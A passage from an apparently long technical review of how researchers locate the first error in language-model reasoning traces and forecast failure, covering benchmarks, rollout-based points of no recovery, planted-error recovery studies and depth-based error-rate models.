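A high score on ProcessBench also wouldn't show that a system can handle long traces, because the solutions average fewer than nine steps. DeltaBench is a closer test of long reasoning, with traces that average 4,418 tokens and cover programming, science and general reasoning as well as mathematics. Annotators marked whether each section contained an error, whether it was useful and whether it began a new strategy. According to Chen and colleagues, the labels leave out errors that the model later corrected, so they relabelled their 13 traces sentence by sentence to include them.

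They then gave GPT-5 two prompts. It found 66% of the wrong sentences with a prompt written for judging single steps, but only 4% with DeltaBench's own prompt, adapted to judge sentences instead of sections. The 4% isn't an official DeltaBench score, and 13 traces is a small sample, but the large gap shows how much these results depend on the prompt.

Newer benchmarks require more than finding the first error. *GPRM* (2026) describes PRMBench, which requires finding every wrong step, and Agent Error Bench, which also requires identifying which module of an agent was responsible.

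### Why finding the step is harder than noticing an error

A judge can tell that a trace is wrong from an absurd final result, but to find the first error it must also work out which earlier step caused that result. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that even recognising a sound solution is generally easier than locating the error in a flawed one.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges of agent traces. The best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but correctly identified the first error in 65.8% of traces. A trace without errors counted as correct if the judge flagged nothing.

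Part of the gap arises because locating an error takes several correct judgments in a row. To place an error at step 4, a judge must accept three sound steps and then reject the fourth. A judge that was right about each step 81.6% of the time, independently, would do this in 0.816⁴, or 44%, of such traces. The measured figure is higher, presumably because many of the traces were short and because a judge's mistakes are not independent.

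The labelling rule also inflates step accuracy. Once an agent makes an error, Fan and colleagues label every later step that depends on it as wrong, until the agent corrects the error or starts something unrelated. Suppose an agent goes wrong at step 4 of 10 and never recovers. A judge that marks steps as wrong only from step 6 onward still gets eight of the ten labels right, but it has missed the first error. The models in the study also tended to label too many steps as correct, which makes late detection more likely.

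*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses an even blunter rule, counting every step after the first error as wrong, and acknowledges that this may not reflect real reasoning. First-error accuracy is more useful for deciding where to restart a trace.

### Where an error arises and where it shows

Suppose Ann has 12 more coins than Bob, who has 5. A model writes b = a + 12 when it should write a = b + 12. It then solves its equation correctly and concludes that Ann has −7 coins. The first wrong step is the equation, although the error only becomes obvious in the last step. A checker that reads forward and accepts the equation as plausible will mark a later step as the first error.

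Wang and colleagues designed a method called PRO to tell the two apart. A language model first checks whether each step follows from the question and the steps before it. If a step passes, the model also checks whether it is a sound basis for the next one. If the step fails this second check, the model divides the suspicious stretch into smaller pieces and checks again, in case the problem came only from cutting the trace too coarsely.

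The error becomes visible at the earliest remaining problem. The model then proposes up to five steps where the error might have arisen, rewrites each one and repeats the checks. If rewriting a step removes the inconsistency, that step is considered more likely to be the source. The source is then chosen by comparing the proposed steps.

The gains on GSM8K were small. Compared with GoV, a method that only checks forward, PRO raised accuracy on flawed solutions from 71.0% to 76.8% with Qwen2.5-72B and from 79.7% to 80.7% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Accuracy did not improve with Qwen2.5-32B. PRO also wrongly rejected sound solutions more often than GoV did with three of the four models.

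Looking at later steps helped more on the medical traces, where a wrong diagnosis can look reasonable for several steps. With Qwen2.5-32B, the share of first errors found rose from 27.6% to 40.0%, although accuracy on sound traces fell from 81.8% to 71.1%. On the number triangles, PRO scored slightly below GoV on the smallest problems but scored 57% to GoV's 47% on the largest. This supports the idea that looking at later steps helps more when an error has further to spread. Both methods still got much worse as the reasoning got deeper.

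The final comparison contributes more to PRO's accuracy than any other part. Without it, Qwen2.5-32B found the first error in 44.9% of flawed GSM8K solutions, compared with 68.1% for the full method and 56.3% with all three of PRO's additions removed. Checks against later steps seem to show that something is wrong, but not reliably where it began.

PRO looks for the origin of an error with the whole trace in view, so it is a detection method. Someone watching a trace as the model writes it doesn't yet have the later steps that would expose the mistake. Wang and colleagues prove that a checker that looks only backward can't always find the inconsistencies that their two-way test would reveal, though this follows almost directly from how they define the tests. A live monitor will sometimes have to wait for later steps to expose an error, which may by then be many steps old.

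### False alarms that spread

Automated checkers can also spread their own mistakes. When Chen and colleagues' tool wrongly flags an early claim, it can also flag the steps that depend on it. On the 13 relabelled traces, the tool caught 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of its flags were right. Of the false alarms, 44% were carried over from an earlier flagged claim.

In one trace with 150 checkable sentences, the tool flagged unbroken runs of 18 and 98 steps. The run of 18 resulted from the tool rejecting one true statement, that any sum of consecutive integers is the difference of two triangular numbers (1, 3, 6, 10 and so on). For example, 4 + 5 + 6 is 21 − 6. The tool's web search had found a similar but different claim, which the tool mistook for a refutation. The tool caught every real error in this trace, but fewer than one in ten of its flags were correct.

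The number of flagged steps is therefore a poor measure of how many mistakes a trace contains. It would be safer to treat a run of flags as one alarm and check the first flagged step before restarting the model. If that flag is false, restarting discards correct reasoning.

### How early errors begin

*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* makes the strongest claim about timing. It reports that more than 85% of failure onsets fell in the first 30% of the trace when DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B worked on AMC and AIME problems. Gemini 3 Pro judged each segment, and the researchers counted an onset wherever an invalid segment followed a valid one, so one trace could have several.

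There may be less time to act than this suggests, because relative position makes errors look earlier than they are. If a model makes its first error at segment 12 of a trace that would otherwise have had 40 segments, the error is 30% of the way through. If the model then spends a long time trying to recover and the trace grows to 120 segments, the same error is 10% of the way through. The first 30% of the longer trace is 36 segments, nearly the whole length of the trace without the error.

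The study's results suggest this happens. Wrong traces had many more segments than correct ones, and most of the extra text came after the onset. Harder questions may also need longer traces, so the errors may not account for all of the difference. A forecaster can't use a percentage of the final length anyway, because that length is unknown while the model is still writing. The number of tokens before the first error, compared with the usual length of correct attempts at the same question, would be much more informative.

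Short traces cause a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues found that many errors in GSM8K and MATH solutions came in the first four steps, but these solutions average only five to seven steps. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) report that 68.1% of first errors by AI agents on scientific tasks came at the first step, but the median trace from the frontier models in their dataset had two steps.

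When the first error occurs also depends on the task. In AgentProcessBench, agents searching for information often failed at their first step, for instance by calling a tool incorrectly. On τ²-Bench, which involves long conversations with a user, first errors tended to come later, when the agent broke a policy or misread a new request. Errors may well begin early in many mathematical traces, but the 85% figure is weak evidence for how early, and it doesn't apply to agents.

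*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* also reports that 43.5% of failed traces had exactly one invalid segment. The rest of the reasoning in those traces may not have been useful, because the judge could mark later segments as valid even if they built on the error. Under Fan and colleagues' rule, the same trace might have dozens of wrong steps.

Token entropy, averaged over each segment, rose sharply at the onsets compared with nearby segments, and was higher in invalid segments than in valid ones. Entropy is therefore a promising signal, and the researchers use it to trigger GUARD, their method for redirecting a trace. However, many spikes may be false alarms, because most segments are not onsets. Suppose a trace has 40 segments and one onset, and spikes occur at 80% of onsets and 10% of other segments. Such traces would average 0.8 spikes at onsets and 3.9 elsewhere,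 so only about one spike in six would mark an onset.

Finally, the researchers went back to the last valid segment before each onset and sampled several new continuations. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one continuation reached the right answer. This share depends on how many continuations they sampled. If each continuation has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, at least one will do so 19% of the time with four continuations and 64% of the time with twenty.

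In the remaining failures, which could be nearly 80%, no sampled continuation succeeded even though the judge had found nothing wrong with the last segment before the onset. Many of the questions may have been too hard for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In other cases, the model may have chosen an approach that it couldn't finish, without writing anything false. The first wrong step would then come after the attempt was already likely to fail, and a monitor that looked only for errors would raise an alarm too late.

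## Finding the step after which the model no longer recovers

Researchers can also find where an attempt fails without judging whether any step is valid. They cut a trace after a given step, have the model write several new continuations (rollouts) from that prefix, and count how many reach the right answer. The chance that a rollout from a prefix ends correctly is the prefix's continuation value. If five of eight rollouts succeed, the estimate is 0.625. Once the value falls close to zero and stays there, the attempt is lost, even if nobody can identify a false statement.

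### From training labels to a measure of failure

Researchers first used rollouts to label training data for process reward models, which need a label for every step. Experts are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, judged each step by its potential to lead to the correct answer. They had a language model finish each partial solution several times. Under their "hard" label, a step was good if at least one of these rollouts reached the correct answer. Their "soft" label was the fraction of rollouts that did.

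They compared the hard labels with human judgments of 160 steps from GSM8K solutions. When LLaMA2-70B generated four rollouts per step, the labels matched the human judgments 86% of the time. More rollouts made the labels less accurate, probably because a flawed prefix then had more chances to reach the correct answer by luck.

Testing every step this way takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) reduced it with bisection in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. They tested the prefix that ends halfway through a wrong solution. If any rollout succeeded, they searched the second half, and if none did, they searched the first, halving the remaining steps each time. With eight rollouts per prefix, testing every step of a 32-step solution takes 256 rollouts, while bisection needs about five prefixes, or 40 rollouts. Their full method,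 OmegaPRM, also reused old rollouts and produced 75 times as many labels for the same computation.

The search can be even shorter if it starts near where the first error is likely to be. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) found that the position of the first error depends strongly on how hard the question is, and chooses the starting step based on that difficulty. In its worked example, this takes two tests instead of three.

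The method of Luo and colleagues finds the step after which the model no longer recovers from its errors. They describe this step as the first error, which is only true if the model never recovers. When the model corrects a wrong sign during a rollout, the rollout succeeds and the search moves past the mistake.

### Three types of failure

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, gave this step a precise definition. Let Vₜ be the continuation value after step t, with step 0 meaning the question alone, and let T be the last step. The best reachable value at step t is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

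V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

The point of no recovery is the first step at which the best reachable value is 0.1 or less. The rule uses a maximum because estimates from a few rollouts are noisy, and a prefix with no successes may come just before one with several. A simpler rule, choosing the first step with the lowest estimate, picks the same step in only 15% of cases for the smaller of the two models studied and 12.5% for the larger.

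The definition sorts wrong traces into three types. In a capability gap, the best reachable value is 0.1 or less from the start. In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end. In the remaining traces, it starts above 0.1, then falls to 0.1 or less partway through and does not recover.

| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, Qwen3-4B | Share of wrong traces, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% |
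| Lost partway | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% |

The last two rows follow from the paper's counts. The models made at least four attempts at each of 35,854 hard mathematics problems, with a limit of about 16,000 tokens per attempt. These attempts produced 28,699 wrong traces from the 4B model and 24,871 from the 8B model. The researchers merged short paragraphs so that every step had at least 400 tokens. They ran eight rollouts each from the question, the first two steps and every second step after that, then retested some prefixes with sixteen rollouts.

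"Capability gap" is a stronger name than the evidence supports. It means only that the sampled rollouts almost never succeeded when each was limited to 4,096 tokens, far fewer than the original attempt used. If a problem needs 8,000 tokens of work, rollouts that start from the question alone would fail even if the model could solve it with a higher limit. Rollouts from later prefixes have less work left to do, so they are more likely to succeed within the limit, but only if the trace hasn't already gone wrong by then.

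Some capability gaps are probably grading errors. The grader couldn't parse the answers in 2,853 of the 4B model's wrong traces, all of which were classified as either capability gaps or lost partway. The model also produced wrong traces on only 18 algebra problems from the MATH dataset, yet 88% of those traces were capability gaps. Algebra is one of the easier subjects, so when a model fails the same algebra problem every time, the reference answer or the grader may well be wrong.

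### How late the point of no recovery comes

Among the traces where the model became unable to recover partway through, this happened at a median of 70% of the way through for Qwen3-4B and 75% for Qwen3-8B. If the first wrong step usually comes early, the model could still have recovered for a long stretch after it.

Still, a typical trace already had a poor chance of success for some time before the point of no recovery. The best reachable value just before that point was usually low, though it was above 0.25 in some traces.

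The median also excludes every trace that was hopeless from the start. These capability gaps make up more than half of the wrong traces for both models, so counting them as lost at step 0 would bring the median for all wrong traces down to zero. Most wrong traces in this study therefore had no late turning point to forecast.

The token cap may make the median look later than it should. When an attempt at a long problem goes wrong early, rollouts from its few good prefixes can run out of tokens. The trace then counts as a capability gap instead of an early loss, so the median excludes it.

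### Noise in the labels

A few rollouts give only a rough estimate of a small probability. The table shows how often a prefix would test as unrecoverable if rollouts were independent. A prefix tests as unrecoverable when its observed success rate is below 0.1, which means no successes in four or eight rollouts, or at most one in sixteen.

| True success rate | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
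|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 41% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.02 | 92% | 85% | 96% |

A prefix with a true success rate of 0.2 is well above the threshold, but it shows no success in four rollouts 41% of the time and in eight rollouts 17% of the time. If this happens at the last good prefix, the estimated point of no recovery is too early. Going from eight rollouts to sixteen hardly reduces the risk of rejecting such a prefix. It helps much more to prevent the opposite mistake, where a nearly hopeless prefix passes because of a lucky success.

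Testing more prefixes of a trace makes it more likely that at least one rollout succeeds by luck. Suppose the researchers test ten prefixes with eight rollouts each, and every prefix has a true success rate of only 0.02. There is an 80% chance that at least one of the 80 rollouts succeeds. The trace then seems to have been recoverable at first, and its estimated point of no recovery depends on which prefix produced the last lucky success. Retesting with sixteen rollouts should remove many of these cases, but not all.

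Subhnil and colleagues also labelled a smaller set of 4B traces using half as many rollouts per prefix. The two sets shared 815 traces that were labelled as lost partway in the smaller set. With twice as many rollouts, 84 of these (about 10%) received a different label, nearly always a capability gap. This counts only changes in the type of failure, not in the exact step.

They also replayed a bisection search on the smaller set's stored rollouts. It came within two steps of the labelled point in 80% of traces and tested 6.6 prefixes per trace. Because the search used the same rollouts that had produced the labels, this result measures how much computation the search saves, not how accurately it locates the failure. At eight rollouts per prefix, locating one failure would still take about 53 rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens each.

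Every rollout also has to be checked against the correct answer. This is possible when studying failures or training a forecaster, but not when monitoring a model on a question whose answer is unknown.

Checking only the answer also gives credit to rollouts that succeed through bad reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2 on artificial grade-school problems whose steps a program can verify. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. Larger models may do this less often. The continuation value is still the right quantity for forecasting whether the answer will be correct, but a high value doesn't show that the reasoning so far is sound.

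### How an early mistake can lead to a late loss

A model's first wrong step can come well before the step after which it no longer recovers. In an invented ten-step trace, the model drops a minus sign at step 3, and researchers sample eight rollouts after every step.

| Step | What the model writes | Successful rollouts out of 8 | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 5 | 0.75 |
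| 1 | Sets up an equation | 5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | Simplifies it correctly | 6 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Drops a minus sign | 3 | 0.375 |
| 4 | Solves the altered equation | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | Restates the result | 0 | 0.125 |
| 6 | Begins to check the result | 1 | 0.125 |
| 7 | Checks it against the altered equation and accepts it | 0 | 0 |
| 8–10 | Writes up the answer | 0 | 0 |

The first wrong step is step 3, at 30% of the trace, and the point of no recovery is step 7, at 70%. Dropping a sign at step 3 immediately lowers the chance of success, but some rollouts started between the two steps return to the original question and find the missing sign. The check at step 7 is the last good opportunity to find it, and after that check fails, the model treats the result as settled.

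If a model makes a sign error at step 3 and no rollout corrects it, step 3 is both the first error and the step after which the model no longer recovers. Subhnil and colleagues use this example to explain their definition. A model can also become unable to recover before it makes an error, as when it has already committed to an approach it can't finish.

The late median doesn't contradict the study that found most errors in the first 30% of a trace, because that study located invalid steps, and did so in traces from a different, smaller model. Neither study located both the invalid step and the step after which the model no longer recovers in the same traces, so the usual gap between them is unknown.

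Step 5 also shows why this point is hard to forecast. None of the eight rollouts from step 5 succeeded, but one from step 6 did. At step 5, an observer can't tell whether the trace will become recoverable again, because that depends on text the model hasn't written. Subhnil and colleagues prove that when the best reachable value can still vary with that text, nothing computed from the prefix can always give it exactly. A forecaster can still estimate the chance of success from the current prefix, which is usually enough to decide whether to stop or restart.

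### Recovery from planted errors

A more direct way to test when a wrong step matters is to insert a mistake and see how the model continues. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution with the result of one equation changed. In one problem, they changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In another, Gemini 3 Flash called the wrong number a typo and corrected it.

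| Model | Accuracy from a correct beginning | Accuracy after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

Each figure comes from 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The gap between the small and large models is far too big to be chance. For the larger models, a wrong sum in a grade-school problem is a very weak predictor of a wrong final answer.

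These were short solutions that the models had not written themselves. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used the models' own long traces. They tested nine open reasoning models on 600 competition problems that all nine had solved. At five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of its length, they inserted a wrong step, a false fact or other disruptive text, then sampled eight continuations.

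Most models nearly always recovered, meaning at least five of the eight continuations were correct. Early insertions did more damage than late ones, probably because a model has more correct work to check a false statement against later in a trace. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. Recovery also made the traces longer. After a wrong step, traces grew by an average of 32% for the 1.5B model and 9% for a 7B model of the same family.

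Changes that introduced no errors often did more damage than false ones. When another model paraphrased the trace so far without changing its meaning, final accuracy fell more consistently than with any other intervention. The paraphrases removed many expressions of doubt, such as "wait", and the models continued in the more confident style. Adding "Wait" after an insertion raised recovery on logic problems, usually by a few percentage points.

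Whether a trace can recover also depends on which model continues it. Von Recum and colleagues disrupted traces 30% of the way through and then switched models. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% of problems when it continued the 1.5B model's traces, while the 1.5B model recovered on 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's, about the same as on its own. The point of no recovery therefore depends on both the prefix and the model continuing it. A stronger model might recover on many of the traces where a 4B model can't.

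These recovery rates are probably too high for ordinary failures. All the models could solve every problem, and every trace was correct until the researchers changed it. A planted error may also be something the model was unlikely to write, which would make it easier to spot than the model's own mistakes.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, varied task difficulty. They introduced an error into one step of each trace that Gemma-2-9B had completed correctly, cut the trace there and had the model continue. The error carried through to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on MMLU (general knowledge) and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The last figure may be somewhat high. An automatic rule had counted one group of cases as carried through, but human annotators judged that the model had ignored the error in 40% of them.

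Of the three tasks, only GSM8K had changed numbers instead of misleading statements, so the researchers also tested each kind of error on the other tasks. Misleading statements carried through in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers carried through in 64.5% of cases on the multistep arithmetic problems in BIG-Bench Hard. The difficulty of the task mattered more than the kind of error. Fewer errors carried through with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning.

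The 3.9% is hard to reconcile with the collapse of similar-sized models in *Fragile Thoughts*, which also used GSM8K. One likely reason is that Aravindan and Kejriwal always changed the result of an equation, which the next line usually needs, while Jia and Mu could change a number that the rest of the solution didn't use. Recovery rates from planted errors depend a lot on such details, so comparisons within each study are more trustworthy than the rates themselves.

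### Which failures another attempt fixes

Retrying is the simplest remedy when a model fails a problem, but it doesn't always work. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) compares plain retries with other interventions on 1,423 cases in which a Qwen3 model of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters had failed a problem at least once. The problems came from code prediction, GSM8K and graduate-level science questions.

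Retrying draws from the same probabilities. If the model gives a high probability to a wrong token at a crucial place, most retries will choose it again. The researchers therefore also tried making the choice more random at one point, or mixing in the predictions of a version of the model from before its reasoning training. Mixing can make a different token the most likely one, which retrying can't do.

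Retrying alone was enough in 43% of cases. In another 37%, retries failed at least half the time and some other intervention did better by at least five percentage points. Nothing the researchers tried worked in the remaining 20%. The 37% is probably inflated, since they picked the best of four interventions after seeing the results. With about ten attempts per intervention, one lucky success can raise the success rate by about ten points.

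They also tested whether the token probabilities of the failed attempts could help choose an intervention. The probabilities carried some information, since retrying rescued 65% of the cases in one group formed from them but only 40% in another. A rule that chose an intervention for each case raised the success rate from 16% to 29% among the cases where retrying worked poorly and another intervention worked better. The rule did worse than retrying on the remaining cases, and the two tied at about 37% overall. The gain therefore depends on knowing which cases retrying handles poorly, and the researchers had identified those by trying every intervention first.

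Subhnil and colleagues suggest that the failures a retry fixes are the near misses and the traces lost partway. This is roughly right but not exact, because a trace does not get the capability-gap label if rollouts succeed from any of its prefixes, including one that already contains a useful idea. If the model rarely has that idea, starting again from the question may still fail.

For a weak model, there may be little worth keeping in a failed trace. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failures by a model with an average accuracy of 27.8%. Only a third of them contained a false equation that the researchers could locate, and in about half of those it was the first step. At most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning followed by a false equation. Most had no correct beginning to return to, so repairing the trace meant solving the whole problem again. Telling the model what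 had gone wrong raised the success rate of a second attempt from 15.1% to 18.5%.

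## Forecasting failure from the depth of the task

Some forecasts use the depth of a task, which is the number of steps that each depend on the one before, instead of a reasoning trace. Adding 500 numbers one at a time has a depth of 500, and anyone who knows how often a model gets a step wrong can estimate its chance of a correct total before it starts.

A forecast based on the depth of the task gives every attempt at a question the same chance of success, so it can't show which of two attempts is going wrong. It can still help someone decide whether an attempt is worth making, or whether to split the task up or let the model run code.

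### A constant chance of error

The simplest model assumes that each step is correct with probability p, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, which falls to one half at

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

The 50% horizon is the number of steps at which a model has an even chance of having made no errors. If errors are independent, it is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it makes the horizon about ten times as long.

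Forecasting success on long tasks from short ones is risky because small differences in accuracy per step compound. At 200 steps, a model with 99% accuracy per step succeeds 13% of the time and one with 99.5% succeeds 37% of the time, yet a test of a few hundred single steps could hardly distinguish the two. Measuring success directly on long versions of the task is safer.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun popularized the argument, which he presented in a March 2023 debate on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". He applied it to tokens. If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, a text of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Even if e were one in 10,000, a 10,000-token trace would have only a 37% chance of staying correct.

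Tokens are a poor unit for this, because most of them matter little to the answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) separates k key tokens from the rest and gives each group its own error rate:

P(correct) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a trace of 10,000 tokens contains 50 key tokens, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and every other token has a one-in-a-million chance. The trace then has a 60% chance of being correct, and nearly all the risk comes from the key tokens. Doubling the trace's length without adding key tokens would hardly change the forecast. However, it is difficult to identify the key tokens before the model has written them.

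### Half-lives for AI agents

For most real tasks, nobody knows the number of dependent steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. The research organisation METR had tested agents on 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and estimated how long each would take a person. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute's worth of human work. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life would be its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

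Ord's model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it more reliably. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close given how noisy the data are.

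In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and the rate seemed to fall for every AI model. The choice of curve matters most for tasks that demand high reliability. Two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time.

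The fall in the failure rate may not be real, however. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate is constant within each task. For example, suppose half the tasks have a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half have 10%. Average success on ten-minute tasks is 63%. A single constant rate would then predict 6% success on one-hour tasks, but the average is 27% because the agent completes more than half of the easy ones. A plot of success against task length would therefore look as if the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Ord raised the same possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

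Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish between the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, two ten-minute runs carry the same total risk as one twenty-minute run, so both short runs should succeed as often as the long run does. If the rate rises as a task goes on, both short runs should succeed more often than the long one.

Zhao found no AI model for which this test clearly showed a falling rate. For the five frontier models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5, the test suggested a rising rate. Runs launched together can fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, so Zhao also repeated the test comparing only runs from different batches, and the result held.

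In the second release, the result depended on where the human times came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten frontier models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that a twenty-minute task is just a longer version of a ten-minute one. If longer tasks are also harder per minute, the failure rate will seem to rise even if the agent doesn't get worse as it works. A curve of success against task length can give a reasonable average for similar tasks, but it doesn't show whether a particular attempt becomes safer or riskier as it goes on.

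### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether the error rate stays constant. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Every model was almost perfect on the first turn except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each.

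The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Qwen3-32B did best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, but its chance of having made every update correctly fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, so the assumption of a constant error rate was wrong for these models.

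Accuracy could fall late in a conversation because the conversation is long or because the model has begun to imitate its own mistakes. To separate these causes, researchers rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect when the whole history was correct, but their accuracy at that turn fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose.

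The paper calls this effect self-conditioning, where a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Larger models handled long conversations better but still showed self-conditioning. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully remove it.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This result may not carry over to a single long trace, where an early error is part of the argument the model is continuing. In the experiment, the model started a fresh trace each turn, did not see its earlier reasoning, and rarely referred back to its earlier answers.

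Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. The researchers measured this by finding the largest number of words a model could add correctly at least 80% of the time when given them all at once.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
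| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. Both are from 2025, and current models would probably do better. The step counts may overstate the depth the models handled, because a model can add numbers in separate groups and combine the subtotals.

### An error rate that rises with depth

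Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, replace the constant error rate with one that grows along the chain. At step d the chance of an error is

ε(d) = a + b·d

where a is a base rate and b is the amount added at each step. Adding up the errors over d steps gives an approximate chance of completing all of them:

P(d) ≈ exp(−a·d − b·d(d + 1)/2)

The paper presents this expression as an upper bound. For GPT-4o it uses a = 0.02 and b = 0.001, so the error rate is 2.1% at the first step, 4.2% at step 22 and 7% at step 50. At depth 22 the two terms are 0.44 and 0.253, which sum to 0.693, so the bound is exp(−0.693), or about one half.

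The data come from puzzles in which a language model rearranges a row of 8, 12 or 16 items into a target order by swapping neighbours. Depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves the puzzle. The table compares the rising-error model with a constant error rate of 3.1%, chosen here so that both give a 50% chance of success at depth 22.

| Depth | Constant error | Rising error | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
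| 10 | 73% | 77% | 78% |
| 22 | 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| 30 | 39% | 34% | 34% |
| 50 | 21% | 10% | below 10% past this depth |

The researchers fitted a and b to this same GPT-4o curve, so the close match in the last two columns shows only that the formula has a suitable shape. A constant rate also fits fairly well up to depth 30, although a statistical test on 5,000 puzzles rejected it. To test whether the model can forecast failure, someone would have to fit it on shallow puzzles and then predict the results on deep ones.

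The proposed cause is also mostly untested. The researchers argue that attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text, spreads more thinly as the chain grows, so the model loses track of the current state. They measured this spreading in five open models and found that it grew with each step, but they calculate that it accounts for only about 11% of the required rise in error. They attribute the other 89% to a weakening of attention on the most important earlier positions, but they did not measure that weakening.

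Across twelve models, the depth at which accuracy fell to 50% ranged from 19 to 31. Guo and colleagues call this depth the Deterministic Horizon. They limit the claim to tasks that require exact tracking of a changing state, where any deviation means failure, and explicitly exclude summaries, dialogue and most grade-school word problems.

The depth a model can handle reliably, its horizon, differs between tasks. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 50% at depth 29 on these puzzles, but it could add more than 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test, even at the stricter standard of 80% accuracy. One swap in a puzzle isn't equivalent to one addition, because the model must also decide which swap to make. A forecaster therefore needs a separate horizon for each kind of task.

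The researchers also sorted the failed traces by what went wrong:

| Failure | Share of failed traces |
|---|---|
| State transposition (mixing up parts of the state) | 35% |
| Misapplied operation | 27% |
| Stopping too early | 21% |
| Going round in circles | 11% |
| Complete hallucination | 6% |

The first two categories are consistent with errors that build up step by step. Stopping early and going in circles, which make up about a third of the failures, may have other causes, so a formula based only on errors per step at best summarizes several processes.

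On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the twelve models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% when they could call a search program. The program solves the whole puzzle exactly, so no tool could help more. The remaining failures occurred when the models passed the puzzle to the program or copied out its answer.

Other interventions did much less. Encouraging the models to reason for longer added about one percentage point, and telling them the optimal depth added 4 to 7 points. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 traces of the ideal length also added about one point. The researchers see this as evidence of a limit in the architecture, but a result from one small model and one small training set can't establish that.

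### A threshold instead of a steady leak

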